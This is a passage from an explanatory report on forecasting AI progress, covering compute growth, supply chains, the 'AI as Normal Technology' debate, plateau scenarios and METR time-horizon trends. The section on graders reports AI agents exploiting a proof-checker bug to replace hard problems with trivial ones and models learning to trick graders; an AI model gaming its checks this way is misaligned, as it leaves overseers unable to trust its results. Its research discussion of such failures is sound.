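Growth in chip sales has slowed but is still fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of computing capacity is also growing more slowly. Epoch AI earlier put its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while a November 2026 entry in its *Data Insights* gives 2.6-fold for the latest year. Under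 the logarithmic rule, that slowdown would cut the hardware stock's contribution to progress by about a fifth.

The leading developers have so far avoided this slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled in that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, which left them plenty of room to expand. But if a 20% share grew by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, the two companies could grow only as fast as the industry. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic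 growth dramatically.

Epoch AI doesn't expect a "wall" when the room for growth runs out. Companies that spend the same amount each year still add chips, the chips still improve, and researchers can still train new models with the compute they have. But the additions matter less over time, both for the reason in the worked example and because hardware ages. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. A developer that bought the same number of equally good chips every year would therefore stop enlarging its frontier training fleet after about four years. After that, only better chips and algorithms would help.

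Training also competes with customer use for the same chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Serving that demand brings in revenue to buy more chips, but leaves a smaller share of existing chips for research.

### Memory, packaging and power

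Even with unlimited money, developers could not buy chips faster than the supply chain makes them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the chips' finest features. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest step in production. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the constraints in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, rather than the processors themselves. Manufacturers can relieve such shortages by building more factories, so the shortages are more likely to slow growth for some years than to end it.

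AI's total power use rises with spending on chips, even as the chips become more efficient. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020. But Epoch AI notes that computation per dollar has improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips still requires roughly as much power as it used to. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

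Developers have nearly exhausted one source of past gains, which is using fewer bits for each number. Chips can do arithmetic about twice as fast when each number takes up half as many bits, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit and 4-bit ones. By that rule of thumb, going from 32 bits to 4 makes a chip about eight times as fast, which is worth 0.9 points in the example above. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce the number of bits further.

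The construction schedule also suggests slower growth, though it is weaker evidence. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing power of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In its list of planned sites, the largest grows from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling every ten months. Schedules slip, and a list made 18 months ahead probably misses some projects. Developers can also train a model across several sites, so the size of the largest one doesn't limit how much computing power they can use.

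### Do ideas get harder to find?

Spending will have to slow, so decades of steady progress would need hardware or algorithms to keep improving by a constant factor each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which is an encouraging precedent for hardware. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is lower, at about 1.3-fold a year, or a doubling every two and a half years.

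The best-known study of how much research effort steady progress requires is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity across the United States economy halves about every 13 years. Chips improved at a steady exponential rate for decades only because the industry kept enlarging its research effort to offset falling productivity.

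Algorithms matter more for AI and are harder to predict. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from threefold to sixfold, or 0.48 to 0.78 points a year in the example. Even the lower figure exceeds the contribution of hardware prices, but the record covers little more than a decade, during which the field grew very quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay discussed below, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor note that the number of papers on AI and machine learning doubles in less than two years. A field that kept doubling every two years would be about a thousand times larger after twenty. Human researchers alone could not sustain that growth. AI systems might do much of the work, but progress might then accelerate rather than stay steady.

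Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more papers bring proportionately more progress. They cite a study in which Johan Chu and James Evans analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. They add that AI researchers have a history of crowding around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of the last ten years.

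This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it may seem. Chu and Evans measured how often new ideas displace old ones, but Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements. Researchers can keep using one design for a long time and still get several times more out of the same hardware each year. The citation evidence does give reason to doubt that they would quickly find a replacement if the transformer stopped improving.

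If capability follows the logarithmic rule, it is unlikely to rise in a single straight line from now to the 2050s. It would rise quickly while spending keeps multiplying, then more slowly. If only hardware kept improving, at 1.5-fold a year, capability would rise 3.5 points in twenty years. Current trends would deliver the same gain in less than three and a half years.

### AI as normal technology

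Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the most influential case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI's effect on the economy into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and finally whole sectors reorganise around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't change the economy just as suddenly.

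Electrification is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by electrifying their existing buildings. The large gains came when they redesigned the factory around the production line, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

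Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk of crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

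The same caution limits how fast AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed developers to collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could not put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so AI may have to go through such a loop separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

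Their figures on use date from August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Adoption has since been very fast in at least one demanding field. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Professional habits may be unusually easy to change in mathematics, since errors in proofs don't injure anyone.

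### Later statements and replies

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to shape them between an advance in capability and its effects. They were surprised that interest in their earlier essay grew after the release of GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Their forecast of slow change never depended on capabilities ceasing to improve, and they said that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either.

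The guide also distinguishes a product's availability from its use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

Their more recent work concentrates on the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026), they and their co-authors try to measure this gap. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary (2026), they propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. This gap matters for forecasts of adoption because a firm can rarely hand over a job to a system that does it well only most of the time.

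Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, thinks the central disagreement is over whether AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI are outside the systems, such as regulation and slow-moving institutions, and that a better technical design would not remove them. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

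They also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander objects that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people with modern training, data and software, whose abilities improve as their tools do. That answer is fair, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because a team's success could be credited to human ability even if the team relied heavily on AI.

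Other critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a foreseeable future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. A technology that did this would be very different from electricity. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* observes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered transformation within decades quite fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. People's reasons for liking the essay don't affect whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The other two objections mostly show how much upheaval their supposedly moderate forecast already includes.

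### Slow impact without slow capability

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast a slow rise in AI's effects, not linear growth in its capabilities. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say their argument would hold even if progress in methods became arbitrarily fast. Their forecast is compatible with any of the four growth curves for capability.

Slow adoption gives governments extra years to deal with harms that build up only as many people use AI, including mass unemployment and the failure of services that have come to depend on it. Other harms, such as an engineered pathogen, need only one capable model and one user, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't delay them.

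The speed limits the essay describes are also weaker for attackers. Hospitals adopt AI slowly because they answer to regulators and courts, and because their mistakes hurt their own patients. A criminal group has fewer such reasons to wait. Military use may also follow different rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude it from their analysis.

Inside AI companies, adoption can be extremely fast. Epoch AI estimates that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, was recently doubling about every month. These researchers know the tools well, work mostly on software and don't have to wait for a new product. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model that only its developer uses, slow adoption by everyone else gives no protection.

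Slow adoption could still slow capability growth by limiting developers' revenue. Developers can't keep raising their spending on chips for long if customers take decades to find profitable uses for AI. Revenue has not been the constraint so far, as Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But if AI takes decades to raise economic growth, the leading developers will eventually be able to expand only as fast as the chip industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, they could outgrow the rest of the industry for up to about five more years, and a dangerous capability could arrive in that time.

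## What could stop AI short of broadly superhuman ability?

If returns are logarithmic, progress slows once developers stop multiplying their inputs, but it never ends. A plateau requires a stronger cause, such as an input that runs out or a weakness that more computing power can't fix. Two detailed plateau scenarios, one from the OECD and one from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, each combine several such causes.

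### How the two scenarios explain the stop

In the OECD's "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best models of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Hobbs and colleagues suggest this could happen if larger models and more training in reasoning stop bringing gains, if developers can't get enough data or computing power, or if investors pull out. If current methods reach their limits, progress would stall only if researchers also failed to find a new method as important as the transformer. The paper also gives reasons to doubt this scenario, as past trends suggest that some useful innovations will appear by 2030, and even disappointing methods would probably bring small gains.

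*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, describes a more specific scenario called "The Plateau". Companies use up the high-quality text on the internet, and synthetic data (training material that AI models generate) proves costly and ineffective. The companies then rely on trial-and-error training, in which software grades each attempt. But models learn to trick the graders, and every new field needs its own grader. Meanwhile, businesses take years to adopt AI, and a trade war frightens investors. By late 2026, nobody can pay for ever-larger training runs.

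Investment and capability both kept rising through 2026, contrary to that timetable, but the same causes could still take effect later. Hobbs and colleagues mention rapid progress until 2027 followed by a plateau as one possibility. Neither group presents its scenario as a prediction.

### Running out of text

The amount of data used to train frontier models has grown 2.6-fold a year since 2010, much faster than people produce new text. When fresh text runs out, developers can train on the same text several times or have a model paraphrase it. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how much this helps. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns, and fitted the formula

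error = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of reused ones. A reused token is η times as useful as a fresh one, where η is between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants. η falls as a developer reuses the text more, so the total benefit ηD′ levels off.

Their fitted values imply that, for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 fresh tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth at most about four times the original text. That could at most halve the last term of the formula. The limit is lower for larger models. At 70 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 0.6 times the original text, which would cut the last term by less than a fifth. This extrapolates to models more than 100 times larger than any they trained, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the trend is still good evidence that reusing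 text can't replace new text for long.

Developers have other sources of training data, however. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes models trained to write useful training text from existing documents. Training on this text continues to bring gains where simply repeating the documents stalls. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that models trained naively on their own output can stagnate or get worse. But a developer can let a model search for a better answer than its first one and then train the next model on the result, much as AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have already trained models on millions of self-generated chains of reasoning in which a computer could verify each step. Video is another large source, although a single frame carries less meaning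 than a paragraph.

A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to slow AI progress than to stop it. But it pushes developers towards material that a computer can check, which creates a different problem.

### Skills that stay where answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding the attempts that succeed. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If the resulting skills don't carry over to other fields, AI could keep improving in those where answers can be checked but plateau in the rest.

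*Where and What to Reward* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training several versions of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each. One version was trained on mathematics problems with an automatic checker, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. On open-ended requests, where a judge compared its answers with another model's, its win rate rose from 4% to 30%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from a range of subjects, also won 30% of these comparisons.

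Another version practised on ordinary chat requests, graded by a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. It won 61% of the open-ended comparisons and scored 79.2% in mathematics, almost as much as the specialist. A version that practised mathematics with grades from the reward model won only 34% of the open-ended comparisons, so the large gain required both open-ended practice and a grader that judged the whole answer. However, the models were small, and an AI model judged the comparisons. A reward model also depends on human preferences, so it may be a poor guide to work that people can't judge well.

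Frontier models still do worse on tasks that need judgment than on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) summarises an article on METR's latest measurements, which found exponential improvement on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR had models design new tests for AI, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These gaps don't amount to a plateau, since Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, though much more slowly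 than the forecasts.

Graders can also fail completely. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents reported the cheating and organised a boycott, but they had no way to stop it. If models learn to exploit graders faster than developers can build better ones, more training will make the models better at cheating instead of improving their work. This problem gets harder above human level, because people can no longer check the grader's results against their own.

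### Learning on the job

People get better at a job by doing it, while current models learn almost nothing lasting from their work. Hobbs and colleagues review the available substitutes. The context window, the material a model can consider at once, can hold about eight novels in some models, but its contents disappear when the session ends. A model can also keep notes and search them later. Developers can train it further on new data, or retrain it from scratch at great expense. If researchers find nothing better, AI might never replace an employee who has spent years learning how one firm works, however good it becomes at self-contained tasks.

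The OECD paper also describes a scenario, "Progress Continues", in which models in 2030 still can't learn continually but can do many professional tasks that take people a month. Models might manage much of that work by taking better notes and getting better at choosing what to reread.

Genewein and colleagues add that developers have overcome many earlier limits by adding parts to the basic method, such as tools, search and training in reasoning. They are less sure about faults that may come from training on text collected in advance, such as confident false statements and a tendency to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document. Newer models have improved on all of these, but it is unclear whether that will continue or whether some faults will require a new approach.

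### A collapse in investment

Progress could also stop for lack of money, even if the methods still worked. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of Apollo Global, an asset manager, who finds no financial benefit from AI in American companies outside the technology industry. Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026) describes a similar finding from a long-running Stanford study, that AI "is not yet paying its way". Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the gains in the US stock market in 2025, so a fall in AI shares would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI. War could also reduce funding. Fortune (2026) reports that data centres and chip makers rely on supplies from Gulf economies, and that prolonged disruption there could threaten AI investment.

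So far, investors have stayed. Anthropic's recent stock market flotation was a blockbuster, according to Newsroom America. A crash would leave the existing chips and methods in place. Under the logarithmic rule, a developer that bought no new chips would still progress at about 45% of the recent pace if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year. That could not last long, because chips age and researchers need salaries. Progress in algorithms might also fade once training runs stopped growing, because some of the most important recent innovations bring large gains only in large models, according to an analysis cited by Hobbs and colleagues.

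A loss of investment is the easiest of the proposed causes to reverse. Investors can return, as they did after the dot-com crash, and they would then have cheaper chips and several more years of research to draw on.

### Can AI trained on human work exceed it?

Language models learn mainly from what people have written, so human knowledge might be their limit. Genewein and colleagues discuss a careful version of this argument by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, called the "abstraction barrier". A model can absorb and recombine concepts that people have put into words, but it may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only the science known before Newton. Such a model seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

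If the barrier is real, AI has improved quickly on benchmarks because people wrote them, and it will slow down once it has mastered what people know. Going further would require experiments, so progress would depend on the pace of laboratory work. But the thought experiment sets a very high standard, since no single person in 1650 would have worked out general relativity either. The theory took many scientists more than two centuries, and they had instruments and could test their ideas.

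Recent mathematics is a more useful test. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports the earlier pace on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the 20 months to August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, some only because somebody had found or verified an older solution. The Algorithmic Bridge lists three announcements from ten days in the summer of 2026. Two reported that long-standing conjectures, one 30 years old and the other 153, are false. In the third, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased model, each of which solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten would cost customers about $2,000. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a proof of the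 Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, came in November and alarmed many people in the industry.

These results refute the simple form of the ceiling argument. Mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for generations, and the models could not have copied the solutions because their training texts didn't contain them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research.

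The abstraction barrier is harder to rule out, because people posed these problems using concepts that people had invented, and a single clever example can disprove a conjecture. If an AI system invented a concept that mathematicians then used in their own work, that would be stronger evidence against the barrier. Mathematics also has proof checkers, which can reward a correct step that no person has taken. The ceiling may still exist in fields where human approval is the only available reward.

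### Why just below human level?

Most of these causes have no special connection to human ability. Text could run out, or investors could leave, when AI is far worse than people or far better. The longer AI takes to become broadly superhuman, the more likely progress is to stop first. Suppose progress has a 5% chance of ending for good each year. The chance that it ends before AI becomes broadly superhuman is 64% if that point is 20 years away, 23% if it is five years away, and 10% if it is two years away. Someone who expects fast progress therefore needs a particular reason to expect a plateau before then.

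AI could plateau near human level because it relies on human text and human graders, which become less useful as AI approaches the ability of the people writing and grading. This is the best argument for such a plateau, but it is weakest in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the work. The Centre for Future Generations notes the opposing view that no ceiling is in sight, because AI doesn't share biological limits such as low memory bandwidth and slow communication.

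Human level also covers a wide range of ability. A model might equal the average person in a field long before it equals the best expert, and it will reach those points at different times in different fields. A single cause could therefore stop AI below human level in one field and above it in another.

### Airliners, antibiotics and AI winters

Hobbs and colleagues compare the "Progress Stalls" scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases steeply near the speed of sound, so going faster was impractical for ordinary travel. As this example shows, a plateau can last for more than sixty years while an industry keeps growing. A plateau can also result from cost, since Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades without becoming the norm.

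For AI, though, nobody has identified an equivalent of the sound barrier, a physical effect that makes the next step suddenly far more expensive. Aircraft also passed the speed of birds early and leveled off at a limit unrelated to biology.

The OECD paper's example of slowing progress, antibiotics, is closer to what might happen in AI research. Scientists discovered new antibiotics rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, then more slowly once their methods had found the easy ones. If the transformer and reinforcement learning have already yielded their best results, AI research could slow in the same way. But the paper also gives an example of accelerating progress, DNA sequencing, where new methods replaced old ones between 2000 and 2020 and costs fell faster than exponentially. An observer in the middle of either boom would have struggled to tell whether progress would slow down or speed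 up.

AI's history includes two long slumps, known as AI winters. In the 1970s, programs that had done well on small demonstration problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. A critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 contributed to deep funding cuts in Britain, and American agencies also reduced their support. In the 1980s, companies invested heavily in expert systems, which applied handwritten rules. These systems were costly to maintain and failed in situations the rules didn't cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

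In both AI winters, a technical limit led to disappointment, which led to a loss of funding. This makes the combination of causes in the two scenarios more believable. The winters are poor evidence for a permanent plateau, because both ended. Researchers kept working on neural networks through the second one, and faster computers and larger datasets later made those networks successful. Today's AI companies also have far more paying customers than earlier ones did, but they spend far more, so a downturn could be more severe.

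### General and uneven plateaus

A plateau could be general, with every important ability leveling off at about the same time, or uneven, with AI superhuman in some fields and stuck in others. If training works well only on tasks whose results can be checked, the plateau would be uneven. A lasting collapse in investment would produce something closer to a general plateau.

The OECD paper rates nine abilities on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In its uneven version, "AI as a Narrow Tool", problem solving rises from 2 to 3 through gains in areas like coding and mathematics, and the other eight abilities stay where they are. On the slowest path in the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt discusses the possibility that AI's abilities will remain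 uneven for a long time even within mathematics.

A single capability score can hide such a plateau. If AI gains 20 points a year on half of the tests in an average and nothing on the other half, the average still rises by 10 points a year.

The difference is crucial for warning time, because an uneven plateau prevents only the dangers that depend on the stalled abilities. Breaking into computer systems is a worrying case because an attack either works or fails, so developers and attackers can use automatic checks to train models on it. AI might therefore keep getting better at hacking for years after it stopped improving at management or scientific judgement. AI that excelled at coding and mathematics might also help researchers fix its remaining weaknesses, in which case the uneven plateau would be temporary.

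### A pause or the end?

A temporary stall and a permanent one look the same at first. Scores stop rising, larger training runs give disappointing results, and investors become nervous. Whether the stall is temporary depends on whether somebody later finds a way forward, which no measurement taken during the stall can show. Genewein and colleagues similarly can't yet tell, for any bottleneck they list, whether it would halt progress for years or only slow it down.

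A few years without progress would therefore be weak evidence of a permanent stop. Suppose an observer initially gives a 10% chance that a stall is permanent, and assumes that a temporary stall ends with a breakthrough that arrives at random, after five years on average. The observer should raise the 10% to 14% after two years without progress, 23% after five years, and 50% after about 11 years. These numbers are an illustration, though Hobbs and colleagues think it may be reasonable to expect another innovation on the scale of the transformer within five years.

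The stall may not be real. In 2025, users of a public ranking site did not prefer GPT-4.5 to an updated GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per token of output. They didn't prefer GPT-5 to the older models either, and many people concluded that progress was fading. But on a difficult mathematics competition for American schools, GPT-5 scored 99.6% and GPT-4o scored 42%. Most users never ask questions hard enough to reveal that difference, and some missed GPT-4o's warmer tone.

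Özcan and colleagues reflect this uncertainty by giving their story two endings. In both, progress has stagnated and the leading company bets on one last training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending, the gains are modest, AI shares crash and a mild AI winter begins. In the other, the new system works reliably over much longer tasks and progress resumes. Policymakers treat it as an isolated success, but four months later a rival releases a comparable model that anyone can download.

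## Which curve does the record up to 2026 fit?

The length of tasks that frontier AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and its doubling time has shortened in recent years. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a straight line over the last two years. Neither measure shows a plateau up to November 2026. But three researchers argued in February 2026 that METR's task-length data fit a plateau at least as well as an exponential, and later measurements can be used to test their curve.

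### METR's time-horizon record

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks. They included 66 small jobs from everyday software work and a set of open-ended machine-learning problems designed to take an expert about eight hours. After estimating each model's time horizon h from its successes and failures, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

log h = β₀ + β₁ · d.

Here d is the model's release date and β₁ is the slope. A straight line in log h is an exponential in h, with a doubling time of ln 2 / β₁. For the best models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

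METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but the recent trend became faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, updated tasks | Growth per year, updated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
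| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The speed-up appears with both sets of tasks, but its size depends on which set METR uses. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks and thinks the new ones probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The human times are another weak point, because people have completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the other 26 times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. The doubling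 time could still be biased if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) extended METR's record with a new set of tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates too.

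METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, although the time horizons differ widely in length. Horizons in mathematics are about as long as in software, but METR (2026) estimates that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Why METR prefers an exponential

METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. In METR's updated estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 121 minutes in April 2025. A straight line through those two points rises by 4.7 minutes a month and predicts about 155 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. An exponential through the same points predicts about 340 minutes, which is much closer to the 320 that METR measured.

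The case against a hyperbolic curve has weakened since March 2025, because doubling times have become shorter, as they would on such a curve. But they would also have to keep shrinking, and the latest figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer than the 89 days METR found for models released in 2024 and 2025. This looks more like a single increase in speed around 2024 than a continuing acceleration, although the two figures come from different tasks and are hard to compare.

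METR sees no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing, as it would near the top of a logistic curve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, supports this. It drops METR's assumption that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time they take people, and finds that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed the easier stretch between 2023 and early 2025 and then kept up their pace on the harder one, whereas an approaching ceiling would have slowed them.

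### A sigmoid with its midpoint in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's original data but reached a different conclusion. They fitted a sigmoid, another name for the S-shaped logistic curve, to the 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid and put its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

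A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so the curve must have been at roughly 110 minutes in early June. If that was the inflection point, the ceiling is about 220 minutes.

The sigmoid fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about five minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for the exponential. But both errors were measured on the data used to fit the curves, and the sigmoid has three adjustable parameters where the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

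Their second model offers a reason for a plateau. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r).

The base ability b comes from ordinary training on text and the tuning that follows it. The contribution of training models to reason at length before answering is r, which is zero for models without that training. γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. If b and r each follow a sigmoid, reasoning can start growing quickly just as base ability levels off, and the product keeps growing without a visible slowdown. In the fitted version, base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning does so in June 2026. After that, growth fades unless researchers make another breakthrough of similar size.

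Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result for the product of k technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid, with the inflection points evenly spaced. At first all k grow exponentially, and the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. Each technology soon stops contributing to growth after it passes its inflection point, which lowers the product's growth rate. Once the last technology has passed its inflection point, the product is at least a quarter of its final value.

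In this simplified form, the percentage growth rate can only fall over time, but METR's doubling times became shorter. The fitted model avoids this conflict by adding reasoning only for the AI models that have it, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. It can therefore explain a speed-up only by adding a new technology at the right moment.

This second model has a mean squared error of 204 with sigmoids for b and r and 2,875 with exponentials, but the gap counts less against exponential growth than its size suggests. When γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes METR's own curve, which has an error of only 340, so the exponential version's lowest possible error can't be higher than that. Its reported error is so much larger because Ge and colleagues fitted the model to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and only afterwards measured its error in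 minutes.

### Minutes or logarithms?

The same choice explains most of the disagreement over the simple sigmoid. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimise errors in the horizon itself.

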